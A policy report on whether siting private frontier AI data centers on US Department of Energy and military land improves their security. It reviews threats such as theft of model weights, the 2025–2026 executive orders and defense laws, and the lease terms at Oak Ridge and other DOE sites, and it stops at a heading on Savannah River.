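# Siting AI data centers on US federal and military land for security

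## Why the land around an AI data center matters

Since January 2025, when a presidential order opened federal sites to the industry, the US government has offered some of its land to private companies for large AI data centers. Most of the offers are for land on military bases and Department of Energy (DOE) reservations, several of which began as nuclear weapons plants. A company leases a parcel, pays for the buildings and runs them. Supporters of the policy cite faster permits, access to electricity and security, among other reasons. On security, they argue that the government already controls the surrounding land and can bring in its counterintelligence services to detect and stop foreign spying, including the recruitment of insiders.

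### What a frontier AI data center is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as a group of buildings that run specialized AI chips, share a hardware owner or an operator, and are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart). A frontier AI data center can train a model that matches or beats the best of its time. Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model. The same buildings may also run finished models for customers and for research.

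An AI data center's size is usually measured in electrical power, since the power supply limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The data center figures are outside estimates, and Epoch expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

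AI data center campuses vary widely in size. Epoch AI measured OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 875 acres and Meta's planned Hyperion campus in Louisiana at nearly 2,700 acres. Colossus 1 in Memphis occupies just under 100 acres. At Abilene, the eight buildings that hold the computers cover about a tenth of the campus. Power equipment, cooling plant and open ground take up the rest.

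A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These figures come from a model of an average US facility on grid power, so a real site may differ substantially. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

Developers can be fairly flexible about where they build an AI data center. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the answer takes to cross the globe, so distance from users seldom matters. Training is even less tied to location and can happen wherever there is power. A remote federal reservation is therefore a realistic alternative to a field outside a city.

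### What is worth stealing or disrupting

A spy targeting an AI data center would mostly want information, above all the model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a thief avoids that expense. The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards, which someone prompting the official product cannot do.

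Besides a model's weights, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists as targets the research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into a model (which an attacker could poison) and the outputs (from which a rival could partly reconstruct it). SL5 is the highest of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, according to how capable an attacker a developer's defenses can withstand. At SL5 the attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The chips are also a target, and some are small enough to smuggle, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes.

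It is hard to say how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Harris and Harris (2025) reported in *America's Superintelligence Project* that insiders at AI companies had told them of regular thefts by foreign states, but the insiders are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the claim. The lack of public cases is also weak evidence that thefts are rare. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), data centers have no general duty to report physical intrusions, and few become known. The land around a data center is irrelevant to a theft carried out over the network, because the thief need never go near the site.

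Disruption depends more on physical access. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a large AI data center, worth about $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. These are expert judgments about one building, and the method is redacted in the published text, so they can't support a general estimate. The same team thought the least expensive versions of the attack could be blocked by simple, cheap additions to the building, which need no extra land.

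On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That was an act of war by a nearby state, so it is a poor guide to the threats facing a site in Idaho or Tennessee. Inside the United States, the American Security Project expects physical attacks to come more often from Americans than from foreign governments. It reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other exterior equipment. Some of the hostility is directed at people away from the sites. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local project.

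### What a neighbor can do

The best-known American case of a data center's neighbor raising security concerns comes from Cheyenne, Wyoming. In June 2022 MineOne, a company with Chinese majority owners, bought about 12 acres there and later installed machines for mining cryptocurrency. The land was within a mile of an Air Force base that controls nuclear missiles and next door to a Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon. According to The Japan Times (2023), a Microsoft team warned the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the federal body that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, in August 2022 that the location could let the Chinese "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". President Biden ordered the owners to sell in May 2024.

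CSIS's *Deconstructing Biden's Prohibition of a Wyoming Real Estate Transaction* reports that the committee was concerned about specialized foreign equipment "potentially capable" of surveillance. That finding describes what the equipment could do and does not prove that anyone spied. The case does show that Microsoft could do little about the plot next door beyond writing a letter, and the order came 21 months later. The order was based on the plot's closeness to the missile base, so a data center with no base nearby would have had a weaker claim to help.

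In general terms, nearby land gives an outsider these openings:

- Someone on adjoining land or a public road can watch deliveries, construction and shift changes.
- Computers give off faint radio and electrical signals that can carry information, and a receiver picks up more of them at close range. The draft SL5 standard answers this with shielded rooms and filtered power supplies, again a matter of the building.
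- Small drones can start from close by and cross a fence. FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns that they can film a site, collect data or carry explosives. On the other side, Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data center operators, notes that very few drone incidents at data centers have become public.
- A neighbor has ordinary reasons to meet the staff, and so a chance to recruit an insider: a person with authorized access who steals, sabotages or helps an outsider.
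- Power lines, water mains and fiber cables cross land the developer doesn't own, where others can reach them. A large neighbor can also strain the shared power grid; CBS News aired that worry about Chinese-owned crypto mines, because they draw so much electricity.

An AI developer's closest neighbors are the other tenants in its building. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that several companies often rent racks in one hall, so a Chinese tenant's machines may be inches from an American developer's. They worry mostly about sites overseas, but their argument also applies to federal land, since a fence doesn't protect against a hostile tenant already inside it.

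### Perimeter and distance

A controlled perimeter is a boundary around land where an authority decides who and what may enter and can enforce that decision. Standoff distance is the distance between a protected building and the nearest point an outsider can lawfully reach. A wider perimeter gives more standoff, but a building at the center of a square parcel of area *A* is only √*A* / 2 from the nearest edge, so doubling the distance takes four times the land.

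By a rough calculation from Epoch's measurements, the center of the Abilene campus would be about 940 meters from the edge if the campus were square, and the center of Colossus 1 about 310 meters. Hyperion has three times Abilene's area but is only about a mile wide, so no building there can be much more than 800 meters from the boundary. These distances are upper limits, because buildings are spread across a site. A standoff of five kilometers would require a square site of 100 square kilometers (about 25,000 acres), nearly thirty times the area of the Abilene campus. Several DOE reservations are larger than that.

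Distance between the outer fence and the building gives guards more time to respond to an intruder, as well as giving the site privacy. Thiergart and colleagues call for layers of control from the fence to the building, so that guards are more likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the protected rooms. They want developers to consider this when choosing a site. They also call for guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets, in line with US intelligence rules. They give no minimum distance to the fence.

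Federal guidance is also at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the government's standards agency, covers the computing systems and leaves the site perimeter to a separate effort.

### Three kinds of federal land

"Federal land" covers places that differ greatly in who may walk onto them, and the security argument holds for only some of them.

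Department of Energy (DOE) reservations are large tracts around national laboratories and nuclear facilities. Some are under the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the nuclear weapons sites. Armed guards protect the sensitive areas, and the department decides who enters. But the strictest fence runs around the nuclear facilities. A parcel leased to a company may lie outside that fence, even close to a public road, and would then get much less protection than the size of the reservation suggests.

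The commander of a military base controls the gates, and visitors need permission to enter. Bases are often smaller than the large DOE reservations, and many have towns up against the fence. As on DOE reservations, a leased parcel may sit at the edge.

The Bureau of Land Management, part of the Interior Department, oversees huge areas of open public land in the western states, where people may hike, camp and hunt without asking permission. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors building AI centers on federal land, notes that much of the West's promising geothermal energy lies under land the bureau can readily lease. That may be a good reason to build there, but it isn't a security reason, because the land has no perimeter until the developer puts up a fence, and anyone may still come and go outside it.

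### What a private developer controls

A developer on an ordinary private site controls only its own parcel. It can fence the land, hire guards, search vehicles and refuse visitors, but it has no say over who buys the neighboring farm, what equipment the new owner puts on a roof, or who parks on the county road. Utilities own most of the lines that bring in power, water and data.

A data center's operator also doesn't control the airspace above its site. In May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting operators of certain critical infrastructure request bans on drone flights over their sites. Each ban would last five years and could be renewed, and an operator who saw a drone violate it would call the police (FAA, 2026).

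According to American Security Project, the federal government does not treat data centers as their own critical infrastructure sector, so no single agency is responsible for protecting them, and no general federal rule requires background checks on the people who work in them. The lack of required background checks may be a more serious problem than anything about the land. The group cites industry surveys that found breaches by insiders to be five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders.

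### The question, and the dispute about delay

The security case for federal land depends on whether government control of the surroundings and federal counterintelligence add enough security over a well-run private site to justify any extra cost and delay. A private campus of several hundred acres already keeps outsiders at some distance, and the FBI investigates foreign spying on private land too.

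If recent growth continues, a site designed to be the largest in the world but finished a year late would have less than half the power capacity of the leader. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the record grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year.

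Whether using federal land causes delay is disputed. A lease of federal land can trigger review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, while a private parcel with no federal involvement avoids that review. IFP criticized the January 2025 order for opening federal land without solving the permitting problems this creates, but it also lists federal land among the places where developers could build quickly, because local governments have limited control there. Brookings reports that some counties have already stopped new data centers and that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in several legislatures. In such places, building on federal land could well be faster.

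## What federal policy has required of these sites since January 2025

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, contained the most detailed federal security rules for AI data centers on government land. President Trump revoked the whole order on July 23, 2025. Later orders and laws contain some similar requirements, but these apply mostly to companies that supply AI to the military, regardless of where their data centers are.

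### How the January order chose the land

Under Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the secretaries of defense and energy each had to find at least three sites, "if possible", that a company could lease for a frontier AI data center. Section 4(a) lists ten characteristics that they should look for "as feasible and appropriate":

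- terrain and soil that suit a large construction project
- little harm to nearby communities, natural and cultural resources, or endangered species
- nearness to communities that want to host a data center, partly for the jobs
- nearness to high-voltage power lines
- air clean enough to keep meeting national standards
- distance from waters that would bring in extra federal permits
- few restrictions on land use or rights of way
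- ready access to fast telecommunications networks
- room for access roads and other temporary works
- nothing about the site that would compromise "a competing national security concern"

Only the last item mentions national security, and it protects the government's existing work from the data center. A secretary could use it to rule out land where a data center would interfere with a weapons range, for example, but it gives no reason to rule out land where outsiders can get close to the data center. None of the ten items covers standoff distance, who owns the adjoining land, or whether the parcel lies inside an existing fence. Some of them favor exposed land, since a parcel near a willing town, a transmission line and a fiber route will probably have more outsiders around it than one in the middle of a reservation.

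The omission is a little surprising, because eight months earlier Biden had ordered MineOne's owners to sell their plot beside a Microsoft data center in Cheyenne. Perhaps the drafters assumed that land under the two departments' control would have no neighbors like MineOne. That may be true deep inside a large reservation, but the order did not stop a company from leasing a parcel at the edge. The order links the ten characteristics to a different goal, having every site fully permitted by the end of 2025.

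The order also describes some sites as "cleared", which means only that a department has decided it may legally lease the land. The term is unrelated to security clearances.

### What a company had to promise

Executive Order 14141 largely let applicants design their own security measures. Under section 4(e), a company bidding for a site had to submit a plan with "proposed lab-security measures, including personnel and material access requirements". The order defined these measures broadly, to cover physical, cyber and other threats to the data center's operation and the information inside it, but it set no minimum standard for the plan. Applicants had at most 30 days to write it, along with plans for construction, finance, labor and the AI training they intended to do.

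The secretaries had to consider each applicant's security measures and its ability to carry them out when choosing winners (section 4(g)(iv)). This was one of sixteen criteria, which also included labor standards, electricity prices and competition in the AI industry. The order did not weight the criteria, so a bid with mediocre security could have won because of its power supply. But the last criterion let the secretaries consider any other national security matter, so they could also have put security first.

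Section 4(h) set out terms for the leases. Three of them bore directly on security:

- **Standards (4(h)(iv)).** The company had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These would protect everything on the site, including model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute were to pick them from the "available standards and guidelines".
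- **Model evaluations (4(h)(v)).** The data center's owner or operator had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to help assess the national security risks of models at the site.
- **Investors (4(h)(vi)).** The company had to report who had put money into the site or into the AI models running there. It also had to limit the involvement of anyone whom the secretary of defense or energy objected to on national security grounds.

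The first of these terms looks the strongest, but NIST had little to choose from. Guo and Tomlinson's guidance for the agency and the SL5 standard were still drafts in 2026. A company that signed a lease in 2025 would probably have followed general rules for government computer systems.

Model evaluations could have shown the government how dangerous a stolen model would be. They would not have made the theft any harder.

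The investor term went beyond the government's usual test of foreign ownership, control or influence, which is about whether foreign interests could steer a company with access to sensitive work. The term also covered people who built or operated the site and people who used the models there. On paper, the secretaries could have used it to keep out the kind of hostile tenant that worries Shah and Feldman, but not against the owner of the land next door.

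Other parts of the order would have given more people access to the sites, either remotely or in person. Companies had to plan how to offer their spare computing power to startups and small firms on equal terms. Remote customers are less of a risk than tenants with their own machines on site, but each one is another user to check. The order also allowed different companies to own, build and operate a single site, and each would have had its own staff and contractors.

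The company had to pay for the whole project, including any environmental reviews that agencies carried out for it, and presumably for fences and guards as well. The order gave companies the use of federal land but did not promise them any federal protection. Section 4 does not commit the government to guard a site, screen the company's staff or share intelligence with it.

Section 4(i) was the only part of the site program that called for security regulations with penalties. Within a year, the secretary of defense had to issue "heightened safeguards" for computing hardware at the military sites, and review them annually. The safeguards had to include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The secretary of energy had to impose essentially the same rules on Energy Department land, as far as the law allowed.

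Most of these requirements were conditional. The two secretaries could drop any bidding rule or selection criterion that they didn't think served national security or the public interest. The lease terms had a similar qualification.

### The timetable

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites |
| March 31, 2025 | They invite proposals, with up to 30 days to reply |
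| June 30, 2025 | They announce the winners and set out the lease terms |
| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all construction permits (a goal) |
| January 1, 2026 | Construction begins (a target) |
| January 14, 2026 | The secretary of defense issues the hardware safeguards |
| December 31, 2027 | The data centers run at full capacity (a target) |

Two years for construction was ambitious but feasible, since Epoch AI found that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less time. The order of the deadlines was a bigger problem for security. Construction was due to start 13 days before the hardware safeguards were due, so a company would have settled on a design without knowing the rules it had to meet. Some protections, such as the shielded rooms in the draft SL5 standard, are presumably much cheaper to include in a design than to add to a finished building.

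### What the July order removed

Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), revoked Biden's order in one sentence, without giving a reason or keeping any of its provisions. Most of the new order covers environmental reviews and permits.

The order mentions security only briefly. A data center can become a "qualifying project", eligible for faster permits and possibly financial support, if it "protects national security". But a project also qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and the order covers only AI data centers larger than that, so they all qualify on size alone. Agencies must also ensure that any financial support is consistent with protecting national security.

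The secretary of defense may lease land on military bases to qualifying projects "subject to security and force protection considerations", which is the closest the policy comes to a security condition on the sites. Force protection means keeping troops and bases safe, so the first concern is again protecting the landlord. The wording lets the military impose security conditions on a tenant but does not require any particular ones. The leases would fall under the law on enhanced use leases, which are long leases of military land not currently needed, paid for in cash or in kind.

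The revocation ended all the requirements in section 4: the security plan, the selection criterion, the technical standards, the evaluation agreement, the investor rules and the hardware safeguards. Agencies can still put similar terms into their solicitations and leases, as the Energy Department could for its land at Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. But the president no longer sets a common minimum, so a company's obligations depend on what each agency negotiates.

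Trump's July order also directed the Interior Department to offer sites for data center projects. Biden had limited the data center program to Defense and Energy Department land, and had offered Interior land only for the power plants that would supply it. Much of the Interior land lacks a controlled perimeter, and the order sets no security condition to make up for that.

The Pentagon seems never to have issued the hardware safeguards, which were not due until almost six months after the revocation. In December 2025, Congress told the department to build an AI security framework from existing documents where it could. The law mentions NIST's cybersecurity publications and a Pentagon program for certifying contractors, but no rule on hardware at federal sites. This evidence is indirect, and officials may have written a draft before July.

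### High-security data centers for the government

On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump also released a policy agenda, which the AGORA database lists as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It recommends actions for agencies but sets no deadlines. One section calls for high-security data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a phrase close to RAND's description of the attacker at SL5. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead work with industry on new technical standards for these data centers.

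This goal is more demanding than anything in the January order, but the section is about data centers "for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", which would run AI models on sensitive government data. It does not cover companies that train commercial models on leased federal land. That leaves a gap, because when the military runs a copy of a commercial model, the developer usually keeps a copy too, and a thief can go after whichever copy's weights are easier to steal.

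Two other recommendations in the Action Plan would apply to private land as much as to federal land. Under the first, agencies should keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the energy and telecommunications systems that support AI. Under the second, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and intelligence agencies should help leading developers protect themselves against hackers, insiders and other threats. The plan also recommends opening federal land to data centers, but it describes the sites only as "suited to large-scale development".

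### Data centers as critical defense facilities

*Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), or Executive Order 14299, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, requires the secretary of energy to start a process for designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites as "critical defense facilities", where appropriate. This can look like stronger protection. The July order, signed two months later, left the May order in force.

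The label is mostly about electricity. The order's opening section describes the danger as a loss of power at military and national security sites, whether from an outside threat or a grid failure. If the secretary designates a data center, the power plants and other electrical equipment it needs become "defense critical electric infrastructure". The order does not provide for guards, fences, limits on neighbors or counterintelligence help for the data center. It does speed up security clearances, but these are for work on nuclear energy and its fuel.

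The order set a goal of having an advanced reactor running at a first Energy Department site within 30 months, or by late November 2027. A data center with a reactor next to it would have a more secure power supply because it would depend less on power lines that cross other people's property.

A data center doesn't have to be on federal land to get the designation. Executive Order 14299 also covers data centers "operated in coordination with" Energy Department facilities, which could include a private campus some distance away. The secretary has no deadline for designating any.

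### Rules that follow the military's AI

The nearest thing to a replacement for Biden's security standards is in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, which AGORA reproduces as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI the department acquires. The framework must cover insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft, and set stricter requirements for the most capable systems. At the strictest level, contractors would have to protect AI about as well as the government protects its own national security systems.

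The rules apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the department's AI under a contract or other agreement, whether on federal or private land. A developer could therefore lease part of an Air Force base and train a purely commercial model there without being subject to the rules.

Section 1513 could cover many of the leading developers, because its definition of the military's AI includes the weights, source code and training data. If the Pentagon acquires a model, its developer may have to protect these at its own sites. It is less clear whether this applies when the Pentagon only pays for access to a model, because the law does not define "acquired". Physical security is the least developed part of the text. Congress listed seven topics for the framework in some detail, but none concerns a site's perimeter or surroundings.

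Congress directed the secretary to weigh the benefits of each new requirement in the framework against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the Pentagon must develop the framework required by section 1513, then write it into its purchasing rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the program for certifying contractors. The Washington Examiner reported in *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* that on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that program, which was due to begin on November 10, while it looked for ways to reduce the burden on companies. The suspension makes early enforcement less likely, but it does not cancel section 1513, and the department can still use its purchasing rules.

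A provision of the same law on theft by foreign states, which AGORA lists as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending advanced AI. The agency's AI Security Center will do the work, according to Lawfare. The guidance could help a developer on any land, but companies don't have to follow it, and Congress told the agency to focus on cybersecurity.

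### Orders and bills in 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which partly revives government model evaluations. It requires agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Biden's version would have been a condition of a lease, whereas any developer may choose to join this one. The order prohibits using the framework to create mandatory licensing and does not address where companies build.

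A presidential memo issued that month directs national security agencies to protect leading AI models, and the buildings where they run, against foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The duty falls on the agencies, so a developer on private land might also benefit.

*House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026) reported in early June that the House Armed Services Committee had voted down data center amendments to the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill. Later that month, House appropriators added language to the defense spending bill that would require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

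The House then passed a version of the policy bill with a security rule for leased military land, sponsored by Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican. The rule would bar companies leasing such land from installing or running data center equipment with certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other parts that the Pentagon considers a security risk because of where they come from. It would address sabotage or spying through the supply chain, but would not cover the surrounding land or the people who work at the site.

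The Army objected that the rule could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, as Newsmax reported in *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). That is a small sum for this industry, enough to pay for about 34 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt site. Still, the objection shows how even a narrow security rule can conflict with the aim of attracting developers quickly. On October 6, 2026, with the bill still pending, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the House and Senate armed services committees.

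## Energy Department land at Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River

The Department of Energy (DOE) chose four sites for private AI data centers on July 24, 2025, one day after President Trump revoked the January order and its security requirements. A year later it had picked developers for two of them, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. It turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, at least for now, and seems not to have announced a developer for Idaho National Laboratory. It also took up a fifth site, at Portsmouth in Ohio.

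These sites differ widely in how well they are protected. Neither of the Oak Ridge parcels has any access restrictions, and one includes part of a national historical park. At Savannah River, workers need a badge to enter.

### From sixteen sites to four

The Department of Energy (DOE) began on April 3, 2025, with a request for information covering 16 possible sites. Such a request asks companies for ideas before the government commits to anything. According to DOE's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), the plan was to put data centers next to new power plants, with the aims of American leadership in AI and lower energy costs. Rorie's *DOE selects four complex sites for AI data center deployment* (2025) reported that the department received over 300 responses.

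In *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025), the Department of Energy said it had chosen the four sites because they were "well-situated for large-scale data centers, new power generation, and other necessary infrastructure". Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the projects would make the grid more reliable, strengthen national security and reduce energy costs. He was describing what the country would gain from more AI and electricity, and did not mention fences, guards or counterintelligence.

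According to the Savannah River papers, DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy compared the department's sites as locations for data centers and nuclear plants. Savannah River scored well because it has plenty of land, few hazards and nuclear facilities nearby, which are good reasons to put a reactor there.

Security therefore appears to have had little weight in the choice. Officials may have considered it but seen it as something all 16 candidates had in common, since all were on DOE land. But the sites differ greatly in how much of their land is fenced, and nothing in the announcements suggests that DOE compared them on this.

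| Site | Land | Developer | Plan | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | Up to 100,000 acres | None announced | None announced | Applications closed November 7, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | Parcels of 95 and 150 acres | None | None | DOE turned down proposals for now (August 2026) |
| Paducah | Part of a 3,550-acre site | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8-gigawatt campus, over $100 billion | DOE announced the partnership on July 29, 2026 |
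| Savannah River | About 450 acres, from tracts totaling 3,103 | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation | NNSA chose Amentum for lease talks on July 20, 2026 |

### How a lease comes about

DOE's main authority to lease land to private companies is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy Organization Act also lets the secretary lease land at a facility that is closing or changing its purpose, if the department doesn't need the land at the time. Those leases normally run for at most ten years, although the secretary can include an option to renew for longer. DOE cited the Atomic Energy Act at Oak Ridge. At Savannah River, the government offered leases of up to 50 years.

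Once DOE has chosen a site, the local office runs the process. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the solicitation for Oak Ridge, sets out most of the steps:

1. The office publishes a solicitation that describes the land and what bidders must offer. At Oak Ridge, bidders had from September 30 to December 1, 2025, to reply.
2. DOE scores the proposals, reviews the bidders for foreign influence and picks one or more for lease talks. It can still reject everyone or cancel the process.
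3. DOE and the company negotiate the lease, including the rent and the final security plan.
4. DOE reviews the project's environmental effects under NEPA, and its effects on historic places. The two sides can sign a conditional lease before the reviews end, but until then the company can generally do only preparatory work such as designs and permit applications.
5. The company builds. DOE expected 6 to 18 months for permits, design and financing, then one to two years for construction.
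6. The data center operates for ten years or more. When the lease ends, the company removes the buildings and restores the land.

Many of these sites are contaminated, so DOE must also notify the Environmental Protection Agency and the state at least 90 days before a lease takes effect. Hammett, a cleanup manager at Savannah River, sent such a notice for another lease there and noted that DOE would keep the right to enter the property for cleanup.

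DOE treats a lease as a real estate deal, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases, does not apply. Many federal security rules apply to companies through purchase contracts, so a company that only rents land from DOE probably won't be subject to those rules.

### Who pays and who owns the buildings

The company leasing the land pays for nearly everything and owns what it builds. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for Savannah River, NNSA, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons sites, describes a tenant that finances, builds, owns, operates and eventually dismantles the data center and its power plant. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that projects in Idaho must also be viable without direct government funding.

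Under the terms for Oak Ridge, the tenant takes the land as it is, clears it, and pays for power, water and fiber connections. The tenant also pays any property taxes and provides a bond to cover the cost of removing the buildings. At the end of the lease, the government can keep some or all of the buildings without paying for them.

Bidders at Oak Ridge had to propose their own rent, backed by evidence on the local property market. Where the law allowed, they could also suggest payment in kind, such as computing time for DOE researchers. The announcements for Paducah and Savannah River don't give a rent.

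DOE's lending office can finance up to 80% of the eligible costs of an energy project, including power infrastructure that supports data centers. A tenant that wants such a loan generally has to pay full market rent in cash, because the law limits lending when a project already benefits from other federal support.

### The security terms at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge solicitation set five selection factors, and security came under one of the two least important. Financial capability and the return to the government mattered most, followed by the bidder's organization and experience, and then the project description and the project plan. The security plan was one of 17 parts of the project plan, along with water efficiency, job creation and a construction schedule. DOE also listed four policy goals that could influence its choice, such as use of American suppliers, but none concerned protecting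 the data center.

DOE reserved the right to drop a bidder, or later to end the lease, if it found a serious security risk that the company could not reduce. That is a stronger threat than a low score, but ending the lease on a finished data center would be drastic, so DOE might hesitate to do it for anything less than a major failure.

The plan had to deal with "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". This is close to the security plan in Biden's revoked order, so the requirement survived at Oak Ridge even though no presidential order still imposed it. DOE intended to refine the plan with the winner, using existing standards, and to keep reviewing the site's security throughout the lease. But the clause does not name a standard, describe the kind of attacker the data center must withstand, or mention model weights. How demanding the plan became would have depended on DOE's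 talks with the winner.

The Department of Energy (DOE) could require the tenant to put up a DOE-approved fence at the tenant's expense, but it did not promise to guard the site. The lease covered only land, with no government services unless the two sides negotiated them. DOE staff and agents could enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, so a developer worried about insiders would have to account for them too.

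The solicitation banned structures and activities that would harm the security of the DOE site. The tenant might also have to change its operations to make room for new DOE projects.

The terms on foreign influence were the most detailed. Bidders had to be American companies with majority domestic ownership and control. They and their partners had to disclose foreign connections and report changes within 15 business days. DOE could require a person or company to leave the project, and nobody could appeal the decision.

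An appendix listed stricter clauses that DOE might add to the lease. These would require the tenant to give advance notice of new directors, and of new loans or investments from "countries of concern". The tenant would also have to report internet-connected equipment from those countries, and any company from them that would gain physical or remote access to the project's equipment. That last clause could address the risk of a hostile company renting space in the same building, at least if the company comes from a listed country. DOE also had to approve any sublease in writing.

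Each site office writes its own solicitation, so the terms may differ elsewhere. Savannah River has similar rules on ownership and foreign influence.

### Oak Ridge: two parcels without restrictions

The parcels that the Energy Department offered at Oak Ridge had little of the site's security. Oak Ridge is a good test of the security argument for federal land because it is one of the best-known secure sites in the country.

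The first site was 95 acres just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, at the junction of Bethel Valley Road and Tennessee Highway 95. The solicitation describes it as outside the laboratory's fenced area and lists no access restrictions. The highway divides the site into pieces of about 73 and 22 acres. If the larger piece were square, a building at its center would be about 270 meters from the edge, less than the distance at the privately owned Colossus 1 site in Memphis.

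The surrounding land provides some security, although anyone can drive along the highway. DOE controls the land to the west, including patrol roads, and restricts access to it, so a foreign company could not buy that land and install its own equipment there, as MineOne did in Cheyenne.

DOE also wanted the laboratory, the developer and other industries to work together on the parcel. That may help research, but it would bring more outsiders to the site.

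The second parcel was up to 150 acres at the East Tennessee Technology Park, an industrial park on the site of the K-25 plant, which enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. Non-federal land surrounds the property, and the tenant would have to share internal roads with the neighbors. About 83 of the acres are the old plant's footprint, which is now part of a national historical park. A museum and a viewing platform next to it receive visitors every day.

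An agreement with state and local bodies currently limits use of the footprint to commemorating the plant, so they would have to agree to any data center there. DOE presumed that the building would need to convey the scale of the original, which was a mile from end to end, as seen from the platform. In the words of the solicitation, it should "be constructed to draw attention", which is a very poor requirement for a building that holds valuable secrets. The other 67 acres have fewer historical restrictions, but their perimeter is no better.

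Companies sent in proposals for data centers at Oak Ridge. Pounds reported in August 2026, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that DOE was turning them down for the time being to finish leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. Ben Williams, a department spokesman, gave no other reason and said DOE had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge later. There is no sign that the weak perimeter played a part.

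Local opposition has grown. The two counties around Oak Ridge are introducing two-year bans on new data centers, though the bans don't apply inside the city, where both parcels are. Local zoning rules don't apply to the 95-acre parcel because it is federal property, but DOE expected a tenant on the K-25 land to follow them.

### Savannah River: badges but no clearances

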